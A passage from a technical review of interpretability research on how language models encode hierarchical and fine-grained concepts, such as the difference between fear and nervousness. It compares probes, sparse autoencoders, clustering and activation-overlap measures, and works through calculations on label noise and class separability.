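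In Park and colleagues' account, the vector for a member of a category is the category's vector plus a component at right angles to it. In two dimensions, "animal" could be (3, 0), "bird" (3, 1) and "fish" (3, −1). "Bird" adds (0, 1) to the animal vector and "fish" adds (0, −1), so subtracting "fish" from "bird" leaves (0, 2), which has no animal component. A category with more members needs more dimensions. They propose that the members of a simple category form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. They tested the account on Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 WordNet concepts.

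The additive model of topic, concept and noise has this geometry, and it also doesn't specify how long the added part is. The members could just as well be (3, 0.01) and (3, −0.01).

Two posts, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, question whether the right angles reveal anything about how models organise concepts. They argue that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, including in places where they should not.

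The difference between a child vector and its parent vector can be at right angles to the parent even when the child's words have nothing in common. For example, suppose 100 unrelated words have vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The parent vector is the average of all 100, and the child vector is the average of any 10 of them. The dot product of the parent with the child is 1/100, the same as the dot product of the parent with itself. The difference between child and parent is therefore exactly at right angles to the parent. This requires only that the child's words are also among the parent's, as they always are in WordNet.

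Nava and Wyart ran the right-angle test on Gemma and, as a control, paired each child with a randomly chosen parent. The cosines were close to zero for true pairs and far from zero for random pairs. This control does not answer the objection. In the example with 100 unrelated words, a randomly chosen parent would also fail the test, because its average would not include the child's words. To limit the overlap, they followed Park and colleagues in estimating each concept from an independently selected 70 percent of its words, but a child and its parent still share many of the selected words.

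They also derived concept vectors from their fitted co-occurrence curve alone and again found angles close to 90 degrees. They conclude that the pattern is real but needs no special mechanism for hierarchies, and that the angles need not be exact.

### Reading and editing several levels of a hierarchy

Studies of intermediate layers give more direct evidence because probes operate on those layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined five hierarchies: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. One location chain runs from Osaka to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They used four open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) and kept only the links that the model got right in a multiple-choice test.

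Sakata and colleagues' method, linear hierarchical encoding, treats each step of a hierarchy separately. For the step from city to country in Llama 3.1 8B, it uses eight examples to estimate a linear map that approximates how the model gets from the city's activation at layer 12 to the country's activation at layer 21. Running this map backwards from a country gives a direction in the space of city activations. The method assigns a new city to the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's activation. Because the directions come from the map, the method also works for countries that were not in its training data. They trained it on some branches of each hierarchy, such as Europe and the Americas, and tested it on others, such as Asia and Africa.

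In Llama 3.1 8B, the method placed between 52 percent (research topics) and 93 percent (organisations) of test items correctly, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, placed only 32 to 71 percent correctly using the same activations, even though its training set included some of the test data. So many of the standard classifier's errors came from its choice of direction rather than from information missing in the model.

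Editing activations shows how the levels differ. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction of an item's current parent from its activation, added the direction of another parent, and checked the model's answers at each level. In one successful case, they replaced the direction for Singapore with the direction for the Philippines in the activation for Bukit Panjang. The model then gave the Philippines as the country and still gave Southeast Asia as the region.

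In the table below, a nearby swap is one where the old and new parents belong to the same group. In a distant swap, they differ at every level tested. A change counts as successful if the model gives the new label a higher probability than the old one. A broader label counts as kept if it remains the most probable of all the options. The figures are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Hierarchy | Items | Nearby swap: specific label changed | Nearby swap: next level kept | Distant swap: specific label changed | Distant swap: broadest label changed |
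|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 361 | 42% | 85% | 30% | 63% |
| Research topics | 250 | 8% | 80% | 0% | 17% |
| Persons | 28 | 64% | 96% | 4% | 71% |
| Organisations | 40 | 65% | 100% | 17% | 78% |
| Organisms | 55 | 85% | 96% | 84% | 98% |

The nearby swaps are evidence that the model has separate, usable directions for members of the same category. Except for research topics, they often changed the specific label, and they mostly left the category intact. The category stayed intact partly because many edits had no effect. Of the edits that failed to change a label, 86 percent left the model's top answer unchanged.

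In the distant swaps, the broadest label changed more often than the specific one in all five hierarchies, and the other three models show the same pattern. The number of available labels can't explain this, because each test compares only the new label with the old. The pattern fits the idea that broad contrasts are stronger inside the model, but it may also have a less interesting explanation. Any push towards Southeast Asia is enough to change the continent, while changing the country takes a push towards a particular country.

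Frequency in training text may play some part. In all four models, edits succeeded more often when the item and its new parent had more Wikipedia page views, a rough proxy for that frequency, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.22.

A probe's success in reading a concept from a direction does not prove that the model uses that direction. When Sakata and colleagues applied one hierarchy's map to another hierarchy, it often still placed items fairly accurately, but edits based on it mostly stopped working.

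### How sparse autoencoders divide up a category

Probes and maps need labels, so they can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features, called a dictionary, without labels. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few of these features. Training rewards a small reconstruction error and few active features, and both affect how the dictionary represents narrow concepts.

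Suppose the dictionary has one feature for fear of all kinds. On nervous text, it reconstructs the activation except for a remainder of length δ, which distinguishes nervousness from fear in general. A separate nervousness feature would reduce the squared error by up to δ² each time nervousness occurs, or by up to *f*δ² on average if nervousness occurs in a share *f* of all activations. A dictionary of limited size should contain the features that reduce the error most, so a concept that is 100 times rarer than another needs a remainder ten times as long to get its own feature.

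A larger dictionary has room for features that reduce the training loss by smaller amounts. It may then have separate features for nervousness, terror and worry instead of a single feature for fear, an effect called feature splitting. So what counts as one concept depends partly on the dictionary's size.

Rewarding an autoencoder for using few active features can also make its broad features less reliable. Nervous text might activate both a broad "emotion" feature and a narrow "nervousness" feature. The autoencoder could activate one fewer feature by building the emotion direction into the nervousness feature and leaving the emotion feature off. The emotion feature would then respond to most emotional text but not to nervous text. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone who used the emotion feature as a detector would lose recall on emotional text, so detection problems aren't limited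 to narrow concepts.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), the largest well-known study of the method, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They found that rarer concepts are less likely to get a feature of their own and need a larger dictionary to get one, which is consistent with the calculation of savings.

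### Are classes easier to tell apart in sparse features?

Each number in an activation usually responds to many unrelated things. Splitting the activation into sparse features should make each feature more specific than those numbers. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much more specific in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, using Gemma-2-2B, DeepSeek-R1 and five labelled datasets. They use "neuron" to mean either a number in an activation or a sparse feature.

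For each neuron, they recorded the distribution of its values under each of the *k* classes in a dataset. They then compared the entropy *H*, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, before and after pooling the classes:

separability = √((*H*(all classes pooled) − average *H*(single class)) / log₂ *k*)

The result is 0 if the neuron behaves identically under every class and 1 if the classes never produce the same values. The table gives the average over all neurons in Gemma-2-2B.

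| Dataset | Classes | Original activations | Dictionary of about 16,000 | Dictionary of about 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 4 | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 4 | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 6 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 14 | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 7 | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Sparse features separate the classes better than the original activations do in every dataset, and larger dictionaries do better than smaller ones. Emotions gain the least. They score only slightly below news topics in the original activations, but 0.26 below with the large dictionary. This may be because topics have many features to themselves while emotions share theirs. But the datasets also differ in texts, labels and number of classes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how fine-grained the classes are.

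The score itself somewhat favours sparse dictionaries. Fereidouni and colleagues give a neuron the maximum score of 1 if it is active for only one class. In a large dictionary, some features may be active on only a few texts, which can easily all come from one class by chance.

A second measure supports the same conclusion, though the classes still share some neurons. For each class, Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 neurons with the highest average activation and counted how many were common to all the classes. For parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent in the original activations and 18 percent in the smaller dictionary.

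They also tried to erase one class from the model while leaving the others intact. Switching off whole neurons was more selective in the sparse features in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Dampening each neuron only to the extent that its current value indicated the target class was more selective there in 38 of 40. Evidently, the values of a shared feature can be used to tell classes apart even when knowing only whether it is active is not enough.

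None of these scores measures how well a probe would do, because a probe combines all the neurons and can separate two classes very well even when the average neuron barely separates them. Suppose 100 neurons each separate fear from nervousness with a *D* of only 0.3, and their noise is independent. Each neuron alone has an AUROC of 0.58. The squares of the separations add, so a probe that combines all 100 has a *D* of √(100 × 0.09) = 3 and an AUROC of 0.98.

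### Missing from the dictionary or missing from the model

A model may have a concept of nervousness even if the autoencoder's dictionary has no feature for it. The autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately, and it leaves out whatever would not reduce the average error enough. A concept can be left out just because it is rare. The concept may also be present as a combination of several features, none of which anyone would label "nervousness".

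Probes can help distinguish these cases. A researcher can train one probe on the original activations, another on the dictionary's features and a third on the remainder the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the first probe succeeds and the second fails, the dictionary has lost the concept, and the third should detect it. If the second succeeds even though no single feature tracks the concept, the concept is spread over several features. If all three fail, that suggests, but does not prove, that the model lacks the concept.

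If narrow concepts are missing from a dictionary because they are rare, training it on text where they are common should add them. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) train a sparse autoencoder only on the texts of one classification task, some 10,000 to 100,000 sentences. They train it together with a classifier that has to reproduce the model's decisions from a subset of the features. From a model trained to sort news into four topics, they extracted narrower concepts within a topic, such as technology corporations, and cybersecurity and spam. The model's activations distinguished these concepts even though its training labels did not include them.

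## The same texts probed with coarse and fine labels

Iyer and colleagues studied how finely language models represent emotion. They took the comments in the GoEmotions training data that have exactly one label and ran them through seven open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model to identify the emotion in each comment and recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, just before the model writes its answer.

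For each model, they trained a separate linear probe at each of the three label levels, using 70 percent of the comments for training, 15 percent for tuning and 15 percent for testing.

### More labels lower the score by themselves

The first row of the table gives their results. The other rows are calculations that help to interpret them.

| | 4 sentiments | 7 families | 28 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
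| Macro F1, range over seven models | 0.623–0.654 | 0.514–0.556 | 0.360–0.404 |
| Macro F1, average | 0.635 | 0.532 | 0.379 |
| Best possible score from guessing | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Score if every pair of classes had *D* = 1.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

In all seven models, probes score lower with fine labels than with coarse ones, but guessing also scores lower when there are more labels. Two reasonable ways of adjusting for this give opposite results. The probes do better on fine labels if their score is divided by the guessing score, which gives 2.5 with four labels and nearly 11 with 28. They do worse if we measure how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score they cover, which is 51 percent with four labels and 36 percent with 28.

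A third approach is to calculate what would happen if no distinction were finer than any other. Suppose that all *K* classes are the same size and that every pair has the same separation *D*. The probe gives a comment one score per class and picks the highest. On average, the right class scores *D*/√2 above each wrong one, and with bell-shaped noise the share of correct answers is

accuracy = average of Φ(*z* + *D*/√2)^(*K*−1)

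where *z* is the noise in the right class's score. The exponent is there because the right class has to beat *K* − 1 rivals. Since all the classes are alike, macro F1 equals accuracy. A *D* of 1.8 reproduces the probes' average score with four labels, and the last row of the table shows that the score would then drop to 0.26 with 28 labels. The real probes dropped only to 0.38.

So the fall in macro F1 is not evidence that fine distinctions are harder to detect. It isn't evidence that they are easier either, because real classes differ in size and "positive" is a mixture of twelve emotions, which a single linear boundary may fit badly. Also, most of the distinctions a 28-way probe makes are not fine-grained. Of the 378 pairs of labels, only 86 lie within a family, and 66 of those are pairs of positive emotions. Iyer and colleagues point out that their probes sort all the classes at once and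 so do not test whether a linear probe can distinguish fear from nervousness.

Their results for the models' written answers show the effect of merging labels more directly. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of 28 emotions to choose from, its answers had a macro F1 of 0.242. Replacing each emotion in those answers with its family raised the score to 0.375, and replacing it with its sentiment raised the score to 0.438. Asking the model directly for one of the four sentiments gave only 0.351. In five of the six larger models, the converted answers matched or beat the direct ones on sentiment. The models can therefore score better on coarse labels even when they answer with fine ones.

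However, the conversion does not separate the two reasons for the rise. If fine distinctions are difficult, we would expect near misses such as "fear" for a nervous comment, which become correct once the labels merge. But some wrong answers would also land in the right group by chance, more often when there are fewer groups.

Older results also show higher scores for broader labels. Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on their dataset and got a macro F1 of 0.46 for emotions, 0.64 for families and 0.69 for sentiments. They adjusted the whole model instead of training a probe on fixed activations, so the pattern is not specific to probes. Some narrow labels were still easier to detect than broad ones. BERT's F1 was 0.86 for gratitude, compared with 0.82 for the whole joy family, which includes gratitude, and 0.68 for the fear family. Demszky and colleagues found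 that BERT did best on emotions with obvious verbal markers, such as "thanks" for gratitude.

### Rare labels

The test set contains about six grief comments (15 percent of 39) and about 13 nervousness comments. Missing one more grief comment can change the F1 for grief by more than 0.1.

Grief, pride, nervousness and relief together make up 0.7 percent of the comments but count for a seventh of the 28-way macro F1. If the probes scored zero on these four, the other 24 labels would need an average F1 of 0.44 for the overall score to be 0.38. Coarse labels mostly remove this problem, because they group grief with sadness and nervousness with fear. Part of the difference between 0.38 and 0.53 could therefore come from these four labels having too few examples to learn from.

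BERT's F1 was zero for grief. For nervousness it was 0.35, with a precision of 0.28, and BERT tended to mistake nervousness for fear. That mistake is consistent with the two emotions being close together in the model, but also with a classifier that has few examples of nervousness doing best by choosing fear, the more common label.

### Disputed labels

Demszky and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for gratitude and 0.39 for fear, but only 0.14 for nervousness and 0.10 for grief. They dropped any label that only one rater chose, so the labels Iyer and colleagues used are more reliable than these figures suggest. Some errors surely remain, and they limit the score even a perfect probe can reach.

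Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, derive this limit for AUROC. Let α be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and β the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. When we draw one recorded positive and one recorded negative, there are three possibilities. Both labels may be right, in which case the probe ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies. Both may be wrong, which reverses the ranking. Or one may be wrong, in which case both comments belong to the same true class and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

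measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

Suppose that 30 percent of the comments labelled nervous are not nervous, and that 1 percent of the other comments are. A perfect probe would score 0.845. If two-thirds of the wrongly labelled comments are really fearful, merging nervousness with fear might reduce the 30 percent to 10 percent, and the perfect probe's score would rise to 0.945. The activations and the probe's ability would not have changed. This is one way finer labels can lower a score even when the model represents the finer distinction perfectly.

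The formula assumes that the wrong labels fall on random members of each class. In practice they probably fall on borderline comments, where they lower the probe's measured performance less. A fearful comment that raters mistook for a nervous one will probably still get a higher nervousness score than most of the negatives.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) does not assume that each comment has one true label. Suppose that 60 percent of people would call a comment fearful and 40 percent would call it nervous. A classifier does best by answering "fear", but it will still disagree with a randomly chosen rater 40 percent of the time. With family labels, the minimum disagreement for the same comment is zero, because both answers belong to the same family.

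The floor for the whole dataset is hard to estimate because most comments have only three raters, who are fairly likely to agree even if a fifth of people would have voted differently. The table below shows Inoshita's estimates, which depend heavily on the statistical method. The last row is the error of a widely used classifier trained on GoEmotions.

| | 4 sentiments | 7 families |
|---|---|---|
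| Floor, taking the votes at face value | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Floor, correcting for the small number of raters | 32.8% | 39.1% |
| Floor, treating some disagreement as careless rating | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| Error of the classifier | 35.0% | 38.8% |

Going from four labels to seven adds 3.8 percentage points to the classifier's error and between 1.8 and 6.3 points to the floor. Disagreement among raters could therefore account for anywhere from about half of the extra error to all of it. Inoshita's most cautious conclusion is that at least a third of the classifier's total error comes from disagreement that no classifier could predict.

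A probe for nervousness could still work despite a kappa of 0.14, because a classifier can agree with raters more than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two raters who judge each example with some randomness. The raters agreed with each other at an F1 of only 0.58, but a classifier trained on their labels agreed with them at 0.67. The classifier always gave the answer it had learned was more likely, whereas each rater sometimes gave the other. Low agreement between raters did still predict lower scores for the classifier.

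Some of the disagreement is also systematic. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examines how GoEmotions raters treat six pairs of neighbouring emotions, including fear and nervousness, for which 46 raters had enough data. It compares how often each rater chose both labels for the same comment with the choices of others who judged the same comments, adjusting for raters who choose more labels in general. Some raters tended to merge a given pair while others kept it apart, and the same rater could merge one pair and separate another. Raters seem to draw the line between fear and nervousness in different places, so a probe trained on their combined labels has to learn a compromise, which may be blurrier than any one rater's line.

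### What the clusters show

Probes need labels, which introduce these problems. Iyer and colleagues also grouped the activations with k-means, which divides them into *k* clusters so that each activation is as close as possible to its cluster's average. K-means uses no labels, so any resemblance between the clusters and human categories comes from the activations.

They tried every *k* from 2 to 35 and measured how cleanly the clusters separated with the silhouette score, which compares a comment's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Two clusters scored highest in all seven models. These mostly divided positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative comments) of 0.78 to 0.84, where chance is 0.5. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not divide neatly.

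With 28 clusters, two comments with the same emotion label shared a cluster 14 to 18 percent of the time. Two comments with different emotions from the same family did so 5 to 6 percent of the time, and two with emotions from different families about 3 percent. Depending on the model, same-family pairs shared a cluster 1.7 to 2.2 times as often as cross-family pairs. In every model, fear and nervousness were among the three closest of the 378 pairs of labels, and grief and sadness were among the eleven closest. Anger and disgust were also closer than average, although they belong to different families.

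These results fit the theory that networks represent broad contrasts more strongly than fine ones, and Iyer and colleagues describe the pattern as "overcompression" of the fine-grained labels. But several of the findings are weaker than they look. For example, the silhouette score may simply favour small numbers of clusters. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied it to activations of about 25,000 different words. It favoured ten clusters, which they rejected as far too few.

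Iyer and colleagues also needed 13 to 17 clusters to come close to the best match with the 28 emotions, compared with two to four for the four sentiments. A similar gap would appear even if every emotion had its own tight cluster, because separating 28 groups takes more clusters than separating four. When they replaced k-means with a method that repeatedly merges the closest clusters, the tendency of same-family emotions to share clusters was much less consistent, appearing in 35 to 93 percent of the settings they tried, depending on the model.

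It is also unclear whether the coarse structure originates in the model. When Demszky and colleagues clustered the human ratings, the emotions also grouped by sentiment, with nervousness next to fear. A model that represented emotions exactly as the raters do would show some of the same overlap.

Agreement also depends on which activation is used. In the smallest Llama model, agreement between clusters and the 28 emotions was 0.171 when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical grouping. It was 0.106 without that request, and 0.045 with the request but with activations averaged over the comment's tokens. A monitor that reads ordinary text without first asking the model about emotions may therefore be using activations that are less focused on emotion.

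### Why a probe can succeed where clusters fail

The probes identified the 28 emotions far better than chance, although the k-means clusters barely matched these labels. Both results are possible because k-means weights all directions equally, while a probe is trained to find the direction that separates its classes.

Suppose activations within each emotion vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, and the means of two emotions are 4 apart along one of these directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, two comments with the same emotion are typically √2,000 ≈ 44.7 apart, and two with different emotions are typically √2,016 ≈ 44.9 apart. Dividing the comments perfectly by emotion would give a silhouette score of about 0.004, which looks like no clustering. Yet a linear probe trained on enough data would be wrong only 2.3 percent of the time.

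If the comments also differ between positive and negative feeling, with a separation of 10, dividing them along that contrast lowers their average squared distance from the cluster's centre by (10/2)² = 25. Dividing them along the finer contrast lowers it by only (4/2)² = 4. With two clusters, k-means will therefore split the comments along the broad contrast every time. This shows which contrast is larger, but not whether the smaller one is large enough for a probe to detect.

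Iyer and colleagues averaged the activations for each of 28 emotions and measured how many dimensions the averages effectively occupy. The result was between 8 and 12, out of a possible 27, a sign that the emotions are not just points on a line from negative to positive.

Sajjad and colleagues found the same pattern in grammar. They divided word activations from seven models of BERT's generation into 1,000 clusters per layer, and counted a cluster as matching a grammatical label if at least 90 percent of its words had that label. Between 13 and 26 percent of clusters matched when the labels were detailed parts of speech, which distinguish singular from plural nouns and past from present verbs. With coarser labels such as "noun" and "verb", between 39 and 53 percent matched. For labels based on meaning, using coarser labels raised the figures from 7–16 percent to 15–26 percent.

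They concluded that the models often learn the coarse hierarchy without strictly following its finer divisions. However, some of the increase is automatic, because merging labels can only add matches. For example, a cluster with 60 percent singular and 40 percent plural nouns matches neither fine label but matches "noun" completely. Merging the same number of labels at random would show how much of the increase to expect from merging alone.

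The fine labels were readable: the tagger that Sajjad and colleagues trained on top of BERT to label their data was right 96.7 percent of the time with 48 detailed parts of speech. One of the clusters that matched no label contained past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings. BERT had grouped these verbs by meaning, but a classifier could still tell their tenses apart.

### A comparison that would isolate granularity

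Iyer and colleagues suggest training a separate probe for each pair of emotions, which would remove the effect of the number of classes. One could then compare how well probes separate fear from nervousness and fear from joy, and do the same for many other pairs within and across families.

Each class should also have the same number of examples. A limit of 85 per class would keep all the labels except grief and pride. With 85 test comments per class, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is too uncertain for a single pair to mean much, so the comparison would have to rest on averages over many pairs. Even with equal numbers, sampling error would hurt weak contrasts more than strong ones, so researchers would need to collect more comments with the rare emotions and see whether the gap between near and far pairs closes as the training sets grow.

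Agreement among raters is the hardest thing to equalise. It would take perhaps ten raters per comment, ideally the same ten throughout so that the boundary between two emotions stays consistent. One could then choose comments with equal agreement for the near and far pairs. However, the comments that everyone calls nervous may be those that contain the word "nervous", and a probe could score well on them just by detecting the word. Comparing several levels of agreement would be more informative than using unanimous comments alone. If the gap between near and far pairs shrinks as agreement rises, the labels caused at least part of it. If the gap remains among clear cases that do not name the emotion, even with thousands of training examples, then the distinction between near emotions is harder for a linear probe to read from the activations.

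## Measurements of how far activation patterns overlap

Training a separate probe for every pair of emotions would take a lot of labelled text. Researchers can instead measure directly how far the activations of two classes overlap, which requires far fewer examples and no text-level classifier.

### Distances between whole texts

In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) compared three pairs of classes that they expected people to find progressively harder to tell apart. The easiest pair was computer science and Shakespeare. The second was information security and the theory of computation, two fields within computer science. The hardest was tweets with hate speech and tweets without it, all from the 2020 US presidential election. They ran 100 sentences per class through BERT-large and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. For each sentence, they averaged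 the final layer's activations over all tokens.

The distance between two sentences is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. The separability ratio is the average distance between sentences from different classes divided by the average distance between sentences from the same class, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For example, if sentences in the same class are 0.20 apart on average and sentences in different classes are 0.28 apart, the ratio is 1.4.

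Two classes with the same average activation could still vary in different ways, so Ponde and colleagues also compared their covariance matrices. They reduced the activations to 50 dimensions, calculated a matrix for each class, and divided the size of the difference between the two matrices by their average size. Identical matrices would give 0, but matrices estimated from 100 sentences always differ somewhat, so they shuffled the class labels 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

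| Pair | Ratio, GPT-OSS | Ratio, BERT | Covariance difference, GPT-OSS | Covariance difference, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 | 1.238 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.267 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 | 1.268 (*p* < 0.001) | 1.195 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Hate and non-hate tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 | 0.416 (*p* = 0.025) | 0.492 (*p* = 0.130) |

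The tweets barely separate, but separation in the academic pairs does not decline steadily as the distinction gets finer. For the narrower pair, the ratio is slightly lower in GPT-OSS but higher in BERT, although Ponde and colleagues write that the ratios drop slightly. The covariance difference moves the opposite way in each model, rising in GPT-OSS and falling in BERT. The ratios come without margins of error, so I would not read much into the change in either one. The two fields of computer science look about as separate as computer science and Shakespeare.

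One reason may be that the ratio depends on the spread within each class as well as the gap between classes. Most of the theory of computation sentences are definitions, such as what a finite automaton is, and probably resemble one another more than famous lines from Shakespeare do. A smaller spread can raise the ratio even if the class averages are closer together. The two fields also have distinctive vocabularies, so they may be easier to tell apart than fear and nervousness.

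The tweets differ from the academic sentences in more than how similar their two classes are. Ponde and colleagues took both classes from one collection so that platform and subject would not reveal the label, which makes the non-hate tweets same-topic negatives. But tweets are informal and full of hashtags, and people disagree about what counts as hate. One tweet in the hate class reads "Worship of dictator trump", which many readers would call a political insult. The low ratio could come from how fine the distinction is, the labels or the type of text, and this comparison cannot separate these causes.

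Putting a classification instruction in front of each sentence did not help. For the tweets, the covariance difference fell slightly in both models, to 0.389 and 0.483, and neither value was significant. Ponde and colleagues suggest that adding the same instruction to every sentence makes all the activations more alike. Averaging over the sentence's own tokens may matter too, since Iyer and colleagues found that such averages agreed less with emotion labels than activations at the end of the prompt did.

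Ponde and colleagues also tested two image-recognition networks, in which the activations for cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to those for cars. To test distinctions within a class, they averaged the activations for some images into a reference pattern and measured how much the activations for new images differed from it. Standing cats differed from the sleeping-cat pattern about as much as other sleeping cats did, but Turkish street scenes differed from the Indian pattern more than other Indian street scenes did. They suggest that training may not have required the networks to separate poses, while street scenes differ in vegetation, vehicles and road markings, which the networks may have learned to recognise for other purposes.

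*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), a study of image networks, measured overlap as the share of examples in one class that are closer to an example of another class than to any other example of their own. Concepts in the same broader category, such as vehicles, often overlapped more. The measure is sensitive to class size because a larger class offers more potential neighbours.

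### What a distance ratio implies for a probe

Ponde and colleagues did not train probes on these activations, and they note that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible. A short calculation shows that classification can still work when the ratio is low.

If we scale all activations to length 1, the cosine distance between two of them is half their squared distance. Averaging over pairs then gives

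ratio = 1 + gap²/(2*V*)

where the gap is the distance between the two class averages and *V* is the variance within a class, summed over all directions. A linear probe is affected only by the variance along its own direction, which cannot exceed *V*. A probe along the line between the averages therefore has a separation *D* of at least √(2(ratio − 1)). That is 0.90 for a ratio of 1.406 and 0.15 for a ratio of 1.012. The ratio sets no upper limit on *D*.

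Suppose the variance is spread equally over *k* directions, one of which separates the classes. Then *D* = √(2*k*(ratio − 1)), and the best possible probe makes these errors:

| Ratio | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.012 | 40% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1.358 | 9% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1.406 | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With a ratio of 1.012, a probe could be nearly useless or nearly perfect. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which makes the columns with low probe accuracy more plausible. But the difference between the classes may lie in a direction with little noise, as it did in Holmström and colleagues' language probes.

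Small calculation details also matter when a ratio is this close to 1. With 100 sentences per class, including each sentence's zero distance to itself in the within-class average would give a ratio of 1.01 even if the classes were identical.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much wrong labels could lower the ratio. Mislabelled examples move the two class averages closer together and increase the spread within each class. For the ratio to fall from 1.358 to 1.012, about 40 percent of the labels in each class would have to be wrong at random, which is close to the 50 percent expected from labelling by coin toss. Disputed labels alone are therefore unlikely to explain the contrast with the academic pairs, though they may well have lowered a ratio that was already small.

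### Overlap between tokens

All these distances use one averaged activation per text. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead scored each token by the dot product of its activation with a vector representing a concept, such as the weights of a linear classifier. Their models included Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which handles both text and images. In an image, a token corresponds to a small patch.

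They then compared tokens labelled as belonging to a concept with tokens from samples without the concept. They left out the other tokens in samples that contain the concept, because attention can spread information about the concept to those tokens.

On OpenSurfaces, a set of photographs with labelled surfaces and materials, the share of in-concept tokens that scored above the 98th percentile of out-of-concept tokens grew from layer to layer and levelled off in the middle of the model. At its highest, this share averaged only about 40 percent, so a token-level probe with a false positive rate of 2 percent would have a recall of about 40 percent. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, *D* would be about 1.8.

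Most in-concept scores lie within the range of the out-of-concept scores, but a few are far higher, so their distribution is not bell-shaped. Labeling whole sentences probably causes some of this overlap. When someone labels a sentence as joyful, every word in it counts as an in-concept token, including "the" and "and".

Goldberg and colleagues also offer an explanation in which an attention step picks out tokens with a high score for a concept and adds more of that concept to them. Token *i*, with score *sᵢ*, gives token *j* a weight proportional to e^(γsᵢsⱼ), then adds λ times the weighted average score to its own score.

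In an example with 100 tokens, one token has a score of 2, one has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, and γ and λ are both 1. After one step, the scores are 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The gap between the top two has grown by 57 percent, and the gap between the second and the rest by 13 percent. Repeating the step at first pulls the highest scores further from the others. Eventually attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, and the relative differences among the high scores shrink again.

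They found attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) with this kind of alignment for every concept in every model they studied. Switching those heads off reduced the gap between the highest scores and the rest more than switching off random heads did. The theory does not explain why a few tokens score higher to begin with, and it applies equally to broad and narrow concepts.

### How averaging dilutes a local signal

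A probe may be able to detect a concept in a text from one clear token, even if the activations of most tokens overlap. Goldberg and colleagues tested a detector that flags a sample if its highest token score exceeds a threshold. They compared it with detectors that use the average score, the last token's score or the score of a summary vector for the whole sample, and with prompting the model to detect the concept. For each score-based method and each concept, they chose the layer and threshold that worked best on validation data. The table gives F1 for linear classifiers on Llama, averaged over concepts with more weight on common ones.

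| Dataset | Highest token | Average | Last token | Summary vector | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (objects in photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Pascal (photographs) | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenSurfaces (surfaces and materials) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| PERSUADE (argumentative writing) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| GoEmotions, augmented | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

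The highest token does best on every dataset. It improves on averaging by about the same amount on GoEmotions (0.17) as on COCO, but averaging scores lower on GoEmotions, so the relative gain is 61 percent there, compared with 24 percent on COCO. Emotions score lower than COCO objects with every method. This fits the claim about fine-grained concepts but supports it only weakly, because GoEmotions contains text and COCO contains photographs.

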